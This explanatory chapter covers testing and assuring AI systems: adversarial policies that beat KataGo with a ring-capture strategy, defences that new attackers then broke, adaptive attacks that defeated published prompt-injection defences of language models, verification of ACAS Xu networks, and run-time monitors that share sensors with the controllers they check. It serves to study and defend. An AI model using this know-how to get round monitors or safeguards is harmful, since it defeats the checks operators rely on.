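Simulation can even give some evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the one who had to respond. But human drivers caused these crashes, so the reconstructions cannot include a mistake that only a driverless car would make, such as moving off to make way for a school bus.

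A safety case does not cover hazards that its writers failed to imagine. For example, someone who considers only one car's request for help in a power cut could miss the hazard of the whole fleet asking at once. Waymo therefore uses its crash data to check the safety case after deployment. Citations and near misses can do this much sooner because they are more common than injuries. The school-bus correction passed Waymo's validation before release, yet most of the incidents now under investigation happened afterwards. To judge the safety case, an outsider would need to know which encounters that validation included and whether any of them involved a wrong answer from a remote worker.

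## Go programs that beat champions and lose to weak opponents

Waymo's crash rates come from streets where almost nobody was trying to make the taxis crash. The sepsis alarm and the weather models were likewise tested on the patients and weather they happened to encounter. Such tests measure *average-case* performance, not *worst-case* robustness, which depends on whether someone who searches for a failure can find one.

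A program's average-case and worst-case performance can be very different. Suppose a program makes a disastrous mistake in one situation in a million. Ordinary users will rarely encounter it, and a realistic test set probably won't include it, but someone who knows how to create that situation can make the program fail every time. If L(x) is the loss in situation x, average-case testing estimates the mean of L(x) over the situations that normally occur, while the worst case is the maximum of L(x) over all the situations an opponent can create.

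Researchers have studied this gap closely in the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, plays far better than any human. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches through ways the game might continue. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

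KataGo learned by playing against itself, which is called *self-play*. This gives some reason to expect worst-case robustness, because every training game pits the program against an opponent that is trying to beat it, and an idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how close the real program comes to that ideal. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The new program started from random play and learned only from its own moves, so that it would not imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query this network on any position but had no access to the weights. The new program first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved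 on to stronger ones once it was winning.

The first successful opponent exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. Playing without search, KataGo passed too early and lost 247 of 250 games. After its last move in each game, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the estimates were so wrong because these games looked nothing like KataGo's games against itself. An opponent can thus create a distribution shift on purpose.

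The researchers then added a fixed rule, outside the network, that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The opponent lost all of the next 1,000 games. The researchers then trained a new opponent against the protected program, and it used a completely different strategy. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Training the new opponent took 10 to 14 per cent of the computation that went into KataGo, depending on the estimate.

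The new opponent is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's level. Ratings are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. That assumption fails here, because the opponent beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to amateurs.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. KataGo's developer, David Wu, and other players have independently confirmed the weakness.

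### What KataGo misjudges

Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. A player captures a group by occupying the last empty point beside it. The opponent's strategy has four stages:

1. It places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up to form a ring.
3. The opponent slowly surrounds the ring from the outside.
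4. It fills the last empty points beside the ring and captures all of it.

KataGo can usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the opponent began its encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could have escaped until move 189. A player with a few months' experience might have found the saving moves. In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

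To test whether the ring itself was the problem, the researchers took positions with a ring and changed one or two stones to break it. The changes had almost no effect on the score and none on which groups were safe, yet they greatly changed KataGo's evaluation. Wu has suggested that the network learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups of this shape. For example, the method might pass a count of empty points from stone to stone. This would work for a branching group, but in a ring the count could travel all the way around and include the same points twice. Rings are very rare in normal play, so self-play did little to train the network towards a better method.

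### Three defences and the opponents that beat them

*Adversarial training* adds examples of an attack to a model's training data so that the model learns to resist it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two forms of adversarial training and a change of network design, then trained new opponents against each defended program. Several of the researchers had also worked on the original attack.

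Wu had introduced one form of adversarial training himself in December 2022, when KataGo began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with rings. That share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. The original opponent stopped winning, but an opponent with further training won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Another opponent used a "gift" attack, which exploited an unrelated flaw: KataGo gives away two stones and cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. Wu added both attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the updated ring attack won only 3 per cent of games at the same setting, and the gift attack won none of 200. Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent, which built a larger ring and won 75 per cent of games.

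The other form of adversarial training alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95 per cent of the time at 256 visits. The ninth attacker, trained after the last round of defence, won 59 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

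Tseng and colleagues changed the design to test whether the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional network. Such a network combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer, which might favour local methods. A *vision transformer* can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers trained what they describe as the first vision-transformer Go program to reach professional level. It lost 78 per cent of games to a newly trained opponent and 2.5 per cent to the original one, which had never trained against it. Convolution is therefore not the cause, and the researchers consider self-play a likely remaining candidate.

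The table shows the share of games the new opponents won. The last column gives the computation used to train each opponent as a percentage of the computation used to train the program it attacked.

| Defence | New opponent's attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
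| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The 467 per cent figure seems to favour the transformer mostly because that program had received so little training. The figure also includes the compute used to train the original opponent, from which the new one started. The additional training took less compute than training the transformer.

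The defences did make attacks harder. No new opponent matched the original 97 per cent win rate at 4,096 visits, and several lost most of their strength when KataGo searched more. Nine rounds of defence also weakened ordinary play, since the resulting program lost 66 per cent of its games against the original KataGo. In practice, accuracy and robustness were in tension here, as NIST warned they can be, although a perfect Go player would have both.

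*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer parts reduced an attacking program's success rate from about 70 to 24 per cent. Tseng and colleagues describe this approach as more robust but still vulnerable on a set of ring positions. The reduction is encouraging, but KataGo had achieved larger reductions against existing attacks before new opponents beat it.

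### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

A defence can stop an old attack and still fail against a new one. The gift attack won none of its 200 games against the defended KataGo network, so by the 3/n rule the network's chance of losing to it was below 1.5 per cent. The same network then lost three quarters of its games to an opponent trained after the defence was in place. The 1.5 per cent bound was valid, but it applied only to an opponent that could not change its strategy.

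*Adaptive evaluation* lets the attacker study the defence and optimise against it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on protecting Google's language model, argues that an attacker who knows about a defence will probably do this in practice, so tests with fixed attacks overstate security. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences of language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of these defences, although the original evaluations of most of them had found success rates near zero.

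An adaptive test also needs a clear target. Searching for a system's errors is a stronger test than presenting it with unusual inputs. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such tests for models that generate moves in a board game. One attacker always chooses the legal move after which the model is most likely to reply illegally. For comparison, another plays random legal moves, and a third only steers the game towards moves to which the model assigns low probability.

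Even a long search for weaknesses can stop too soon to find them. The original ring attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) before it suddenly found a strategy that beat KataGo playing with search. A tester with a smaller budget would have reported that KataGo was safe. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers of rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly, so the programs they faced looked robust, but the ninth attacker beat all of those programs. A failed attack therefore shows only that one attempt found no weakness, unlike a mathematical proof that covers every input in a region.

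Tseng and colleagues propose measures that take this into account. A program is *human-robust* if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would consistently do substantially better. None of the defended programs met this standard, because even an amateur can avoid the losing blunders. *Training-compute robustness* is the least computation needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games against the program. Each successful attack sets an upper limit on this quantity, but nobody can rule out an attack that needs less computation. For a 50 per cent win rate, the quantity cannot exceed the computation used to train the program itself, since an identical copy would win half the games.

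*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the attack, raised the question of whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could remove, or endlessly many. The results so far lie between these possibilities. New opponents beat every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested, but most of the attacks were variations on the ring. A person who knows how to stop one ring attack can stop nearly all of them, whereas KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

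Tseng and colleagues still think that training on enough different attacks might produce a fully robust program. The main obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 5,114 GPU-days in the nine-round experiment, compared with 282 for learning to resist them. Searches that need less computation would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which looks for varied situations where a program fails and does so without training an opponent.

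### More search and more training

Wang and colleagues found that more search helps KataGo avoid mistakes. They took ten positions in which it had made a losing move at 1,600 visits, and at 500,000 visits it preferred a winning move in eight of them. With unlimited search, a program would examine every continuation and never make a mistake, so some people might expect faster computers to eliminate the problem.

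But the search needed is impractical. At ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games to the ring attack. The researchers also gave it a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at one million, and it chose a losing move every time. Those positions were probably harder than average, since all came from losses. The opponent had also adapted to search. Its traps closed about eight moves after the decisive mistake when KataGo used ten million visits, compared with about six when KataGo searched less, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see them.

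Search protected KataGo much better against some other attacks. The win rate of the separately trained attacker in the table fell from 81 to 4 per cent when KataGo's search increased eightfold. An operator who had tested only that attack might have concluded that search was enough to protect KataGo.

More training has not solved the problem either. By May 2024 KataGo had used nearly twice as much training computation as the version that Wang and colleagues attacked, and had trained on rings for well over a year. It still lost more than half its games to the larger ring at 65,536 visits. The transformer program became more vulnerable to the original opponent as it grew stronger. That opponent had trained against strong programs and transferred poorly to weak ones, so the result does not prove that strength causes vulnerability, but it does count against the idea that robustness comes automatically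 with skill.

Much larger networks might do better. In May 2024, the KataGo project began releasing a larger network design, which Tseng and colleagues did not test. The project announced another strong network on its website on 22 March 2026. The results above do not show how these networks would perform against opponents trained to beat them.

### How far the result applies beyond Go

Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in most settings. The program is far better than any human, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the program already trains by playing against an opponent. Even so, high average skill did not bring worst-case robustness, so developers of less capable systems in more open environments cannot assume that it will. Wang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. If self-play is the cause, systems that learn from more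 varied experience may not share this weakness. Training against a population of different opponents might also help.

The attackers could also query a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked and play against it for months, an advantage that attackers rarely have against deployed systems. The operator of an online service can limit queries, block suspicious users and change the model while an attack is under way. KataGo's own updates repeatedly made old attacks nearly useless.

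These protections are weaker if an attack on one system also works on another. The ring attacker won 6.1 per cent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent of 142 against ELF OpenGo, though it had not trained against either program. The researchers expect both programs to be stronger than any human. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by hand with the same strategy. An attacker who cannot query a company's system may therefore be able to practise on a similar one that is freely available.

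The worst case matters more when someone gains from a failure. Nobody can choose the weather to exploit errors in a weather model, so forecasters can concentrate on conditions that might plausibly occur, including record extremes. Spammers rewrite their messages until some get through a filter, so its operator should test it in the same way. Driverless taxis are somewhere in between. Waymo's mileage is good evidence about ordinary traffic, but it is little evidence of what could happen if someone practised against a copy of the software before stepping into the road.

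## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a neural network

When an adversarial search finds no way to beat a Go program, a longer search may still find one. For some small neural networks, engineers can rule out specific failures entirely. They state a property the network should have, such as never giving certain advice in a certain kind of situation, and a program called a *verifier* tries to prove that the property holds for every input it covers. This is called *formal verification*, and its best-known test case is a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft.

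### From a table to 45 networks

All large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns of mid-air collisions. A newer family of these systems, ACAS X, computes the best advice in advance from a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises only on horizontal turns. Its developers stored the advice in a lookup table with an entry for each combination of sensor readings. The table needed more than two gigabytes of memory, which raised concern about whether certified flight computers could hold it. The developers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, and together these need less than three megabytes (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, *Reluplex*, 2017).

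Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, determine which of the 45 networks to use. The chosen network receives the other five: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It computes a score for each of five pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary, and a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

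A table is a finite list, so an engineer can check every entry. The networks also give advice for points between the entries, which sometimes makes them better than the table, but nobody can list all their answers. Developers had tested collision avoidance software of this kind in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/n rule, that many independent encounters without a failure would show only that fewer than about two in a million fail. Katz and colleagues wanted to show that certain errors cannot occur.

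### Bounding a small network by hand

Each hidden neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer. If the sum is positive, the neuron passes it on unchanged, and otherwise it outputs zero. A neuron of this kind, called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), is thus either on or off. A toy network with two inputs and two such neurons shows how a verifier works:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

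h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h2 − 2·h1

Suppose both inputs lie within 0.1 of 1, and the property to prove is that y is positive. A verifier can't check each of the infinitely many pairs of inputs, but it can work with *interval bounds*, the lowest and highest values each quantity could take. The difference x1 − x2 is at most 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.2. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h2. The output is lowest when h2 is small and h1 is large, so y is at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and therefore positive, for every pair of inputs in the region.

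The same method fails when the inputs may lie within 0.2 of 1.

| | Inputs within 0.1 of 1 | Inputs within 0.2 of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of h1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Range of h2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Lower bound on y | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| True minimum of y | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In the right-hand column, y is always positive, but the bound of −0.2 is too loose to prove it. The bound combines the smallest h2 with the largest h1, although no pair of inputs produces both. h2 is 0.6 only when both inputs are 0.8, and h1 is then zero. Interval bounds are calculated for each neuron separately, without accounting for the inputs the two neurons share. In a network with many layers, this slack accumulates.

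One remedy is to bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a number. When x1 − x2 lies between −0.4 and 0.4, h1 is never above 0.5 × (x1 − x2) + 0.2. Putting this line into the formula for y gives

y ≥ (x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2) − 0.4 = 2·x2 − 1.4,

which is at least 2 × 0.8 − 1.4 = 0.2. The line keeps the connection to the inputs, so x1 cancels out and the proof succeeds. In this example the bound happens to equal the true minimum, but in larger networks some slack usually remains.

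The other remedy is to treat the on and off states separately, because in each case the network is a linear formula whose minimum is easy to find. The neuron h2 is always on, because its sum never falls below 0.6. If h1 is off, y equals x1 + x2 − 1, which is at least 0.6. If h1 is on, y equals 3·x2 − x1 − 1, which is at least 3 × 0.8 − 1.2 − 1 = 0.2.

Splitting into cases gives an exact answer, but each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any computer could examine one by one. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies these either-or conditions as a major obstacle, because the rest of such a network is linear and standard methods handle it easily. Checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, so no known method is fast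 for every network and property.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a verifier that avoids most of the splitting. It searches for an input that violates the property. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each neuron's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time and splits a neuron into an on case and an off case only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds on every variable as it runs, which can fix a neuron as on or off without a split, as with h2 in the toy network. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

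Reluplex was first compared with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, and it solved each within 93 seconds. The best of the other solvers solved three within the four-hour limit, and two solved none. Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties that matter for flying.

| Property | Checks | Proven | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
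| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Six properties, each about a single network | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing in total. The violation in the last row was a real defect. When the aircraft were well separated in height and the previous advice had been a weak left turn, the network should have repeated that advice or given the all-clear, but Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already revealed a discrepancy with the table, and the developers planned to fix the discrepancy by retraining the network.

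### What verifiers can handle now

Teams that build verifiers compare them at an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the most recent reported edition, which tested seven tools on 25 sets of problems. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, by Wooding (2026), announces a seventh edition for July 2026. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, because a false proof is worse than no proof. It earns nothing if it runs out of time.

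The ACAS Xu networks were the largest that anyone had verified exactly at the time of Reluplex, but they are now among the smallest in the problem sets.

| Problem set | Learned numbers in each network | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Image recognition with transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
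| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| Image recognition (VGGNet16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The tools attempt networks of these sizes but do not solve every problem in each set. The number of learned weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 problems let only one pixel of a photograph change, which probably leaves most of the neurons fixed as on or off. Problems in which all 150,528 input values can change are much harder.

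The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines the two remedies from the toy example. It bounds neurons with straight lines and adjusts the lines to make the bounds as tight as possible. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits neurons into cases. Other tools split the range of inputs instead, which also works for the toy network. Dividing the larger square of inputs into quarters gives positive interval bounds in three of them and a bound of exactly zero in the fourth. Dividing that fourth quarter again completes the proof.

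Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, remain difficult to verify. The image-recognition problems proposed for them use networks reduced to two or three layers, with one standard component replaced by a simpler one. These networks label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. The verifier must determine whether the label can change if each colour value shifts by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

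Camera images pose another problem because nobody can define every picture a camera might take from a given position. One problem set concerns a network that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Its designers attached a second network that generates a picture from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The verifier can then cover a range of positions instead of a range of pixel values. The proof applies only to pictures the second network can generate, which may not include those of a puddle reflecting the sun.

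### What a proof leaves out

A proof is useful only if it establishes the right property. The table of Reluplex results lists 35 violations, but the developers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so after advising a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the other aircraft is far away. The engineers had changed their view of what the property should have been, not the networks. A property that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because an unsafe network can satisfy it. The 84 successful proofs show that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, but they would also hold for a network that always turned towards the other aircraft.

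The proof also assumes that the inputs are accurate. If a radar reports that an aircraft is five kilometres away when it is only one kilometre away, a network can give correct advice for five kilometres and still cause a collision. Engineers can allow for small sensor errors by proving that the advice stays the same when the inputs change slightly, but this does not cover a sensor that has failed completely. At one test point, Katz and colleagues proved that no change of up to 0.025 in the network's inputs alters the advice, but found a change of at most 0.05 that does. They could prove a general version, covering all inputs at once, only for small networks, because the verifier must compare two copies of the network.

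Rounding creates a further gap, because the mathematics uses exact numbers, which computers often only approximate. Reluplex itself rounds its calculations so that it runs fast enough. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates from the original equations if the error exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. Some newer tools, such as PyRAT, account for rounding. Even then, the computer on the aircraft may round differently from the one that ran the proof, which could change the advice when two scores are almost equal.

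The ACAS Xu proofs also cover one piece of advice at a time, but a collision develops over many. Suppose a network alternates between a weak left turn and a weak right turn every second while another aircraft approaches head-on. None of its advice is "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the proven property, but the drone flies almost straight ahead into the other aircraft. This is unlikely because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. To rule it out, though, a verifier would have to track both aircraft and which network is in use through the whole encounter. Any slack in the bounds after one second would enlarge the starting region for the next.

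Verifiers can do this for very small systems. In one of the competition's problem sets, they must determine whether a learned controller keeps a simplified model of a four-rotor drone stable. The proof shows that a quantity similar to energy keeps falling until the drone settles, which covers all future moments. The networks in this set contain only 275 learned numbers, and one of the networks models the drone's physics. The proof therefore applies to a real drone only to the extent that this network matches how the drone flies.

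### Why language models are out of reach

Nobody has comparable proofs for large language models, most obviously because of their size. They have billions of learned numbers, while the largest network in the competition has 138 million and the image-recognition transformers there have fewer than 80,000. Transformers also multiply together pairs of values that both depend on the input, so splitting neurons into on and off cases does not reduce the network to linear formulas. When a model writes a long answer, each word becomes part of the input for the next, and the number of possible texts multiplies at every step.

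Stating the property to be proved is a deeper difficulty, and faster computers would not remove it. "The other aircraft is directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles and distances, and "clear of conflict" is one of the network's five outputs. There is no such formula for a question about medicine or for a harmless answer to it. A verifier could try to prove that replacing certain words with synonyms never changes a classifier's decision, but this would not show that the decision was right. The competition's sentence classifier, with 4,000 learned numbers, suggests the scale at which such proofs are practical.

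### Run-time assurance

Engineers who cannot verify a learned component can sometimes verify the parts of the system around it. In *run-time assurance*, a simple monitor checks each command from the learned component during operation. If a command fails the check, a simple fallback takes over to bring the machine to safety. This is a secure constraint of the kind described earlier, but it acts on individual commands and includes its own fallback.

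Take a drone that must not cross the boundary of an airport. A learned controller steers it, and the fallback is to brake at 3 metres per second squared and hover. From a speed of 12 metres per second, the drone needs 12² / (2 × 3) = 24 metres to stop. The system repeats the following steps every half second:

1. The controller proposes a command, such as flying on towards the boundary at the same speed.
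2. The monitor calculates where the drone would be half a second later if it carried out the command.
3. If the drone could still stop in time from that position, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise the fallback brakes at once, and the controller gets control back only when there is enough room again.

At 34 metres from the boundary, flying on would bring the drone to 28 metres, which leaves enough room, so the monitor allows it. At 28 metres, flying on would bring it to 22 metres, which is too close, so the fallback brakes immediately and the drone stops with 4 metres to spare.

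The safety argument does not depend on the neural network. If the drone can stop in time at the start of one half-second interval, the monitor ensures that it can still do so at the start of the next, whatever the controller outputs. Engineers therefore have to verify only the monitor, the brakes and the switch between them. The monitor must look ahead because the drone has to start braking 24 metres before the boundary.

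A more cautious monitor intervenes unnecessarily more often. If the position reading may be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor has to require 29 metres of room instead of 24. It then intervenes at 34 metres, when the drone would usually have been fine. A drone that keeps braking while it inspects a fence near the boundary cannot do its job, and its operator will be tempted to widen the limits or switch the monitor off.

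In collision avoidance, a false alarm can itself be dangerous. Suppose a monitor triggers a needless emergency turn once every 100 flight hours, and one such turn in 100,000 ends in a collision with a third aircraft. Needless turns would then cause a collision every ten million flight hours. As with the sepsis alarm, reducing false alarms usually means missing more real dangers, so designers have to weigh the two risks against each other.

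A monitor that uses the same sensors as the controller provides much less protection than it seems to. If the satellite receiver places the drone 50 metres further from the boundary than it is, the controller can fly the drone across the boundary while the monitor approves every command. The monitor can fail together with the controller even if its software is correct, which is the usual weakness of layers of protection that share a cause of failure. A separate sensor, such as a radar that measures the distance to the fence, helps only if the same event is unlikely to disturb both sensors.

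Collision avoidance is also harder than keeping to a boundary. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, and the other aircraft may turn, so there may be no manoeuvre that is safe in every case. The natural fallback for ACAS Xu would be the original lookup table, but storing it on board would take the two gigabytes of memory that the networks were meant to save.

### One catastrophic failure per billion hours

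Regulators expect each kind of failure that could destroy a large passenger aircraft to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. They derived this figure from historical accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them. To match that record, a new aircraft's systems could together cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that about a hundred different failures could be catastrophic, which leaves one per billion hours for each.

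No manufacturer can demonstrate such a low failure rate by flying. The 3/n rule requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft, flying day and night, more than 340 years. Regulators therefore judge software mainly by how carefully engineers developed it. EUROCAE, the European body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, explains in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the required care depends on the type of aircraft and the worst effect a failure could have. Software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet level A, the strictest, in a large passenger aircraft, but may only have to meet level C in many small private aircraft.

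Under these rules, engineers must trace each function of the software to a written requirement and test that it meets the requirement. They must also examine what happens when equipment fails or sensors deliver poor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. Engineers cannot trace a neural network this way, because no single weight among the 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network corresponds to a requirement. A trained network of this kind always gives the same advice for the same inputs, so it does not fit the other reason given in EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of its working group on AI, which describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic. The difficulty is knowing what the network will advise for inputs nobody has tried.

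EUROCAE and SAE International have worked since 2019 on a joint standard to fill this gap (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 at SAE). It covers the development and assurance of aviation systems that use machine learning. The working group hopes regulators will accept it as a way to show that such a system is safe enough. The industry commented extensively on a draft in the summer of 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The target was the third quarter of 2026 in the annual report, and the working group's page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

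The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the rules that such a standard would support. On 10 November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the part of the EU's AI Act that contains Article 15, which requires accuracy and robustness. Consultation closed in March 2026. In September EASA had yet to publish its responses to the comments or a second proposal, which would apply the general framework to each field of aviation (Ryan, 2026). It had planned to issue that proposal during 2026 (Bailey, 2025).

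EASA insists that the introduction of AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. Its roadmap sorts systems into four levels, from those that only process information in the background to those that act with little or no human intervention. A version of ACAS Xu that advises a remote pilot would probably belong to the second level, assistance, while a version that turns the drone by itself would probably belong to a higher level. EASA also warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough, because that person needs a realistic role and a workable way to override the system.

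Applicants would have to define the system's intended operating conditions, in effect its operating envelope. They would show that their training data represent those conditions, and that the model works on new data and remains robust in abnormal and borderline cases. After approval, they would watch for declining performance and changes in the data. Formal verification can supply part of this evidence. Collins Aerospace contributed the competition's networks for predicting how long an aircraft part will last, partly to give verification researchers a realistic case from aviation. The properties to be verified include that the prediction stays within an expected range for given sensor readings, and that it moves in the right direction when certain readings rise or fall.

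EASA's approach to AI tools used by approved organisations, such as maintenance companies, follows a logic similar to run-time assurance. A tool needs formal qualification if people rely on its outputs without full, independent verification, but may not need it otherwise. A maintenance company could therefore use an unqualified program to suggest which parts to inspect, as long as the decision to leave a part in service rests on a check that does not depend on the program.

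## Language-model agents given the same task many times

An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same inputs, unlike a collision-avoidance network, which always gives the same advice. With identical instructions, tools and data, the agent can issue a correct refund on one run and a wrong one on the next, partly because tiny rounding differences in the provider's computers can change its choice of words. One successful run therefore shows that the agent can do the task, but not how often it will succeed.

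Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents based on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they concluded that about two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" in an unusual way. Under the engineering definition, an agent's success rate is a measure of reliability. They argue that this definition requires an agreed notion of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions, and that agents so far have none of these. They call the success rate "accuracy" and use "reliability" to describe whether an agent's failures recur on the same tasks, whether small changes trigger them, whether the agent can tell when it has failed, and how much harm the failures do.

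### Two benchmarks

GAIA consists of questions that people find easy but that take several steps to answer, such as finding a web page, opening a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. People typically get more than 90 per cent right. The study used 165 of these questions, and a program compared each short answer with the correct one.

In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent works in customer service. A simulated customer asks for something, such as an earlier flight, and the agent can look up and change database records. It must follow the company's rules on refunds and fees, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and reports high confidence looks both mistaken and overconfident. Nearly all agents had better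 predictability scores on the corrected set.

Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs the researchers changed the conditions:

- **Wording.** A language model rewrote each task in five ways that imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. One version of a GAIA question begins "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
- **Tool faults.** One call in five to a tool ran into a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
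- **Data formats.** A departure time of 14:00 became 2:00 PM, for example, and the field "flight_number" became "flightNumber".

After finishing a task, the agent also had to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

### Success once and success every time

Two measures of repeated runs are in common use, and they can give opposite impressions of the same agent. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

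chance of at least one success in k runs (*pass@k*) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success in all k runs (*pass^k*) = pᵏ

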